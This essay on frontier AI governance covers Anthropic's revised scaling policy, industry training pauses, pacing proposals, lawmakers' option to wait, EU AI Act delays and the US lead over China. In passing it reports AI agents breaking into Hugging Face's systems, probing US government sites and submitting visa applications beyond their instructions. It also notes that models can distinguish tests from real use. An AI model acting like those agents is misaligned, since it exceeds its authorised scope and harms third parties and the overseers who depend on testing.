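The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

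Anthropic's pledge always had an exception for reckless rivals, but it was narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was on course to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

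The original exception might never have applied. The wider one applied if even one competitor was about as advanced as Anthropic and less careful, so from 2024 the pledge required Anthropic to wait only while every close rival took similar care. Few people seem to have read it that way. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

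### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic's reason is that it expects that pausing alone would reduce its influence and that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still contains the same sentence.

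Anthropic gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose. That can be reasonable, since a company can think about such a choice more clearly before it is under pressure. But the old exception already allowed Anthropic to go ahead in the situation it feared. Version 3.0 omits that exception when it describes Anthropic's earlier commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

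Williams and Freund report a second reason, which better explains why the exception wasn't enough. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had reached a higher level, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that finding, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

The rewrite also changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will add stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two rules would often lead to the same decision. When it doesn't know, it can now continue where the old rule required it to wait.

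Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned promises about future models, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing them, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to competitors. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

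### What Anthropic still promises

In Appendix A of Version 3.4, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
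| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
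| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, or when Anthropic can't tell. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in those cases, which may also be the most likely. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay under the first commitment would last a few months at most. The second commitment applies only if every close competitor has strong safeguards. If five competitors were close behind, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be 33 percent.

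Anthropic also has to decide whether a model is highly capable and which situation the company is in. It warns that it will often lack the information to know its situation. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed comes close to the second test. But METR looked at well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI's overall capabilities and to the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI.

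In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well. It is free to pause whenever it likes, but it is no longer obliged to do so when a careless rival is close.

### Whether dropping the pledge was a mistake

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, which might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

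Critics also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, which is plausible given how many copied the original. Anthropic argues that a company that waits alone will fall behind. The critics reply that, if so, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026 they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required.

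Anthropic could have made some promises with little sacrifice, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals and requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for omitting these commitments. Anthropic currently largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

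In Anthropic's defence, they say the company had three choices. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and say why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep. They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

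These three choices leave out a limited pledge. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to three months, for example, or until a less careful competitor had actually overtaken it. Such a limit would have capped what it could lose by waiting. Pausing would also have shown whether the feared situation was real, which nobody can learn if the company never pauses.

### From pausing to pacing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would slow down if others did. Such a statement commits them to nothing until somebody else slows down first. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

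A run of accidents changed the companies' behaviour. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary.

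Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed for a while about whether to stop. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI announced a slowdown four days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

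OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The company estimated that monitoring its models, which is a permanent burden, takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a rival that skipped monitoring could do more with the same chips.

Then, at the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks after incidents with its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look careful while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing has to be predictable and verifiable across frontier developers, and that these decisions were ad hoc. Anthropic's pause illustrates his point, because a rival can respond to a pause only if it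 knows about it, and Anthropic announced this one afterwards.

### Why Amodei thinks time is worth more now

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that more capable models with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one in the incident might be able to take over the entire internet.

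Amodei also argues in the essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI to behave as intended) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

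Waiting has value only if it leads to learning. The Hugging Face incident and the investigations that followed support Amodei's claim that there is now more to learn, but no comparable evidence supports his estimate of how much a year or two would achieve. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

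In that essay, Amodei proposed limiting the speed of progress through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and later between states. He didn't offer to slow down alone, and the only step Anthropic took unilaterally was to give embedded evaluators access like that of its own employees. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would gain time without any company losing its commercial position, which is also why each company would prefer it to slowing down alone.

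### How competitors responded

A few days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for the whole industry to slow down, on the same day the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work (Constantin (2026), *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies.

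Within a day of the essay, Altman publicly agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Constantin (2026) also notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver, but the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it.

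Companies give up much less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down, so this quick agreement is weak evidence of whether they would pace together. In its newsletter *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information covered three pacing proposals that Altman had presented to employees and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

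In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump said that week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so the companies couldn't count on the government to slow their rivals.

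### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

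Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks a substantial delay, because American companies are so close together and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day. A one-day rise can have many causes, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay.

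OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

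### Why stopping one input delays so little

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland gives the following medians and stresses that the ranges around the estimates for the longer wait are wide:

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
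| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Those for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

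The pause in pretraining achieves so little because research and development continue. Researchers can still improve their training methods, run smaller experiments, train existing models further and use those models to write code. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from what they have learned. Only work that needs the new model has to wait. A company that kept up 94 percent of its usual progress during a six-week pause would lose about two and a half days of progress.

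A waiting period for each new model repeatedly reduces AI's own contribution to research, which is now a large part of what drives progress. Suppose research runs at half its potential speed during each 14-day wait because researchers have to use the previous model. Each wait then delays research by a week. If two new models come before the first milestone and four before the second, the milestones are delayed by two weeks and four weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show how a short, recurring wait can delay progress more than a longer, one-time pause.

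How much a six-week pause reduces risk depends on what the time is for. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the risk at first falls at a rate of 70 percent a year once researchers have access to the system. At that rate, six weeks would cut the risk by about 13 percent. But if the aim is to have more research done before dangerous capabilities arrive, the pause adds only two or three days, which would cut the risk by less than 1 percent. Amodei's stated aims, better security and better alignment for this particular model, are closer to the first case. Moving 100 people to that work may matter more than the delay, and Anthropic could have moved them without pausing.

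The estimates also help show how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. If the pause barely slows its research, it won't put Anthropic far behind either. A product that arrives six weeks late could still lose customers to a rival that is only a few months behind. But the pause is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay that substantially changed its position in the race.

### Two readings of the same record

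On one reading, waiting is futile because a company that held out for a year would lose its place to a less careful rival. Anthropic made the first public pledge to pause and then concluded that it couldn't keep the pledge alone. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all say they would slow down more readily if others did, and every training pause with a known length has lasted weeks. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure.

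The other reading is that companies use the fear of rivals as an excuse not to wait. Anthropic widened its exception and then dropped its pledge without ever having been in the situation it feared. The companies that say they would fall behind if they stopped also profit from continuing. Neither company has visibly fallen behind because of the pauses so far. Freedman thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused, so pausing may sometimes help a company keep the people it needs.

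Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence lends some support to this second reading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because employees, customers and journalists reward them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which is the motive Tan attributes to him. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

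That concession matters because Anthropic justified dropping its pledge by saying that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their influence. If influence declines gradually, Anthropic would lose only some of it by waiting a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further. He argues that by racing to the front to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too, and that the example isn't good enough to justify this. Amodei replies to such doubts by citing occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but this is the company's judgement of itself.

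A developer that sincerely fears being overtaken should want binding rules and inspections for everyone, while one that uses its rivals as a pretext should resist them because they would remove its excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators in, and Amodei now calls for legislation, so the evidence for sincerity is somewhat stronger than when Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for doing too little. But companies risk little by supporting a rule that seems unlikely to pass, so how they treat specific bills will be more informative.

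Both readings could be partly true. If each company races only because it expects the others to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, then their fear is sincere and also causes what they fear. The companies' stated reasons can't settle this, since they would be much the same in either case.

The pauses can't settle the question either. Most followed accidents, when stopping also protected the company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the same summer, so neither was waiting entirely alone. Nobody has seen what happens to a leading developer that stops for six months while its competitors continue. If Anthropic extends its delay past January, it could help answer that question by publishing how many customers and researchers it loses and whether its competitors speed up or slow down.

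## Whether lawmakers can afford to wait for evidence

Amodei now wants a law that would slow every frontier developer at once. Lawmakers have their own option to wait, since they can put off voting on such a bill until they know more about the risks.

### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the theory of real options to AI bills. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that governments should often wait, whereas many people think governments should hurry because AI companies move faster than they do. He cites the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who pointed out that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deciding later, not between adopting it and never doing so. A regulator can likewise act now or hold its authority in reserve until it sees where problems arise, so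 anyone assessing a new rule should count the value of that flexibility as well as the rule's immediate benefits.

Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned. In early 2025 he counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases about algorithmic discrimination. He concedes that waiting leaves companies unsure which rules are coming, but he thinks badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to end the uncertainty, could leave everyone worse off.

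Waiting has option value only if a law is hard to undo, because a legislature that could easily repeal a mistake would lose little by trying a law out. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, support this part of the argument better than Rinehart does. They observe that regulatory regimes tend to persist once governments commit to them, and they think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. Lawmakers may also regulate the wrong thing. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

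Rinehart gives three replies to critics who say the risks are too great to wait: regulators already have strong tools, speculative risks are a matter for federal law, and for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The last reply is the weakest, because detecting a danger helps only if someone can still act on it, and Rinehart treats the regulator's option to act later as certain to remain open.

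### Learning more while controlling less

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei mentions this dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he explains why Anthropic didn't press for stricter laws in 2023 and 2024. The company expected that AI might help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have missed the most important risks.

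The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report stresses the speed of change more than Collingridge did. AI changes so quickly that evidence about one generation of models may arrive after companies have released the next.

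They also give reasons to doubt that waiting will produce the evidence. Developers have incentives to withhold important information. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Lawmakers may therefore learn nothing by waiting unless they also arrange to gather evidence.

Both dilemmas weigh two mistakes against each other, and the earlier ±10 example can be extended to compare them. Suppose a proposed law is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. A legislature that waits finds out which, and can then pass a good law with probability s. A legislature that acts now can repeal a bad law with probability r before it does any harm. Waiting is better when

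*(1 − p)(1 − r) > p(1 − s).*

The left side is the chance of getting stuck with a bad law, and the right side is the chance of ending up without a good one. If p is 0.6 and s is 0.7, waiting is better only if r is below 0.55. If s is 0.4 instead, r must be below 0.10.

If repealing a bad law is as hard as passing a good one late, r equals s and the difficulty cancels out. The legislature should then act whenever the law is more likely to be good than bad. Winter and Bullock note that in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Passing so few laws makes early mistakes hard to correct, but it also makes late laws hard to pass, so it doesn't by itself favour acting early or waiting. The choice depends on whether, for AI in particular, it is harder to repeal a bad law or to pass a good one late.

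### How the window closes

A governance window can close when one law overrides others, as nearly happened in the United States in 2025. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban or to follow it with substantial federal rules, so the states would have lost their option to regulate without Congress using its own. They also say that Congress had never before overridden state regulation of an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it federally.

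The White House tried again in 2026, proposing a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it in July as not yet enacted. Supporters of an override fear that companies will face 50 conflicting sets of rules. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually regulate frontier models, but they call the burden of conflicting state rules almost purely hypothetical so far. States can still regulate in the meantime, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed transparency laws for frontier developers.

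Growing dependence on AI could also take away options that lawmakers have now. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. In some countries, more than half the population uses it. This is good evidence that a ban would become more disruptive over time, but weak evidence that lawmakers will lose the ability to regulate. People also depend on cars, aircraft and medicines, and governments still impose safety rules on them. Dependence will probably make a ban impractical before it does the same to mandatory testing.

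The evidence about lobbying is less direct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has reported two consecutive profitable quarters and describes its potential market as worth $30 trillion. Companies with that much at stake can spend heavily on influencing lawmakers, and Amodei has promised substantial money for Anthropic's own legislative proposals. But Anthropic also helped pass the state transparency laws, so a richer industry doesn't always mean fewer rules. To show that lobbying is reducing lawmakers' chance to act, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar bills as the industry grew.

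The idea that public attention fades has the least support of the four. It is plausible, but accidents kept drawing attention back to AI throughout 2026, so the year provides little evidence about what happens in a quiet period.

### How accidents reopen it

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Amodei thinks this made the risks undeniable and policymakers more willing to act. In June, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)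 reports that the order is voluntary and doesn't let the government block a launch.

Another accident followed in the autumn. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and this prompted the White House's AI task force to act for the first time (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report such incidents and began work under a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

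An accident that shows an AI law is necessary also makes the law easier to pass, which is an argument for waiting that Rinehart doesn't use. Lawmakers may therefore have a better chance of passing a law when they most want it than in an ordinary year. In the factory example, by contrast, the option was worth less if a competitor would enter just when the firm wanted to build.

The argument works only for dangers that come with a warning. If the first accident is a catastrophe, laws passed in response come too late to prevent it. Lawmakers may also write bad laws in a crisis. At the federal level, the accidents of 2026 have led mainly to requests and voluntary pledges, which suggests that the opportunity to legislate has only partly returned.

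### What Europe postponed

The European Union passed a broad law first and then delayed parts of it. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
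| Full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 | Postponed |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

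The dates come from Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the news site ComplexDiscovery.

The EU's official reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that companies needed technical standards and other support before they could comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The EU was not waiting to find out whether AI was dangerous. These duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The companies that train the most capable models have separate duties, which the AI Office enforces, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also expanded that office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay is therefore poor evidence that Europe has decided to wait before regulating frontier AI.

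The EU's postponed duties will start on a fixed date unless lawmakers delay them again, while in the United States no such duties will start unless Congress votes for them. A law with a future start date therefore does more to preserve the option to regulate than a plan to return to the subject later. But the EU has already moved the date once, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare. It is too early to say what harm, if any, the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems will cause.

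### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, a team to monitor them, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. At the signing, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

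The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company promised | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that checks whether its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
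| Minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

By February, these deadlines may allow lawmakers to compare six sets of internal standards and ask auditors what access they need. But none of them sets a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet them all before an auditor has reported on any model.

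The accord could also use up the political pressure for a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". Shortly before the signing, Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, partly because Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. What Congress does with the results will determine whether the accord replaces legislation or becomes a first draft of it.

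### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose a course between regulating and waiting. They think AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody knows which rules it will require. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Given the stakes, they would accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. In the terms used for clueless agents, they want to prolong the option to regulate instead of using it.

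Winter and Bullock would first have companies publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Reporting duties can be very light. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect whistleblowers, pay more to attract technical experts, fund government testing of models and help companies guard their models against theft.

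If lawmakers do write rules, Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require extra security once tests show that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks.

Amodei used to favour a similar approach. Anthropic supported transparency laws so that lawmakers could see where the risks were before anyone wrote stricter rules. By June 2026, he thought this was no longer enough. He proposed that outside testing be compulsory for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and that the government have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

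In November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- companies must admit embedded evaluators
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI
- the law must pace the frontier as a whole.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let federal law override the states on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

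The first three principles mainly produce information, but the last two would restrict development immediately. This would delay more capable models and give lawmakers more time. Lawmakers who pass a pacing law therefore use one option, restricting developers, to keep others open longer, such as choosing permanent rules.

### Whether preparation keeps the option open

Preparation improves the decision that lawmakers make later, but it may do little to ensure that they can still make one. In an invented example, a well-informed law is worth 10, a badly informed one is worth 4, and Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing either in time. Preparation raises the expected value from 1.2 to 3. An if-then rule with an 80 percent chance of taking effect in time would have an expected value of 3.2 even if badly informed, and 8 if well informed. Better information and a better chance of acting in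 time each make the other more valuable.

Most of the American measures so far provide only information, and they are easy to undo. The government abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule before it took effect, after Trump revoked the order behind it. A later president could revoke Trump's order too. The review process under his order is also confidential, and a coalition of advocacy groups asked him in September to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If the results stay inside the executive branch, they won't help Congress decide.

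Protecting models from theft does more to keep the option open, because once a foreign government has copied a model, no later American law can take it back. Hiring experts early also helps, since an agency can't recruit and train them in the middle of an emergency.

Winter and Bullock say Congress has so far been totally incapable of passing AI legislation, but they expect a strong response to be politically inevitable if AI becomes clearly dangerous. Both claims can be true if an accident gives Congress another chance to legislate. In that case, the chance for a proportionate response expires early, and preparation matters because it makes a hurried law less clumsy. If no such warning comes, a well-staffed agency may see the danger but have no power to stop it.

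If-then rules address this problem because they don't need another vote, but their usefulness depends on their triggers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. That figure excludes DeepSeek's other costs, but Winter and Bullock reasonably conclude that a fixed threshold can become obsolete before lawmakers can amend it. Amodei's June testing proposal also starts from a threshold, based on computing power, so it could miss capable models that need less.

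Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. That would make the trigger more reliable but give unelected officials more power, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can give agencies. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, which legislators probably replaced to reassure start-ups.

Critics also object that a government with more power to regulate will be tempted to use it too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures only gather information or build expertise. But measures that are safer for this reason also let a government do less when the danger arrives. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers, which would allow the fastest response, because a government could also use them to punish its opponents.

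A narrower power would reduce that danger. Congress could let an agency halt a model's release only after specified test results, with court review and an expiry date for the power. This would do more than the accord or the June order does to keep open the option to regulate. But Congress would have to pass it before the evidence was conclusive, and Rinehart wants lawmakers to put off that kind of vote.

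## Whether the chance of an international agreement shrinks with time

A pacing law passed by Congress would slow Anthropic and OpenAI but not their Chinese competitors, so the United States could slow down alone only until China caught up. If the United States used up its lead early, it wouldn't be able to slow down alone later, when the danger may be greater.

### What a lead buys

Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and stops development for P months. If its rival continues at a fraction v of its usual speed, the lead that remains is

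*L − vP.*

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Length of pause | Lead left if the rival continues at full speed | Lead left if the rival slows to half speed | Lead left if the rival stops too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | none | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | none | 6 months |

Slowing down uses up a lead, just as stopping does. Against a rival at full speed, a leader with a six-month lead keeps some of it for six months if it stops and 12 if it drops to half speed, but either way it delays its own progress by six months. Slowing down is better than stopping if the rival slows a little too. If the rival drops to three quarters of its usual speed, a leader that stops gains eight months of delay before the rival draws level, while a leader at half speed gains 12.

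How much the leader's lead reduces risk also depends on when it pauses. In Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress, a six-month pause cuts the risk by about 34 percent if it comes right after the system is built, but by only 2.5 percent if it comes during the building period.

### How large the American lead is

Volz and Metz (2026) report in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of China's. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. But the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), had put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October,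 the smallest on record.

These figures can all be right, because a gap of a few percent on a test may take many months to close. They are also based mostly on released models, so they could miss a more advanced unreleased model on either side.

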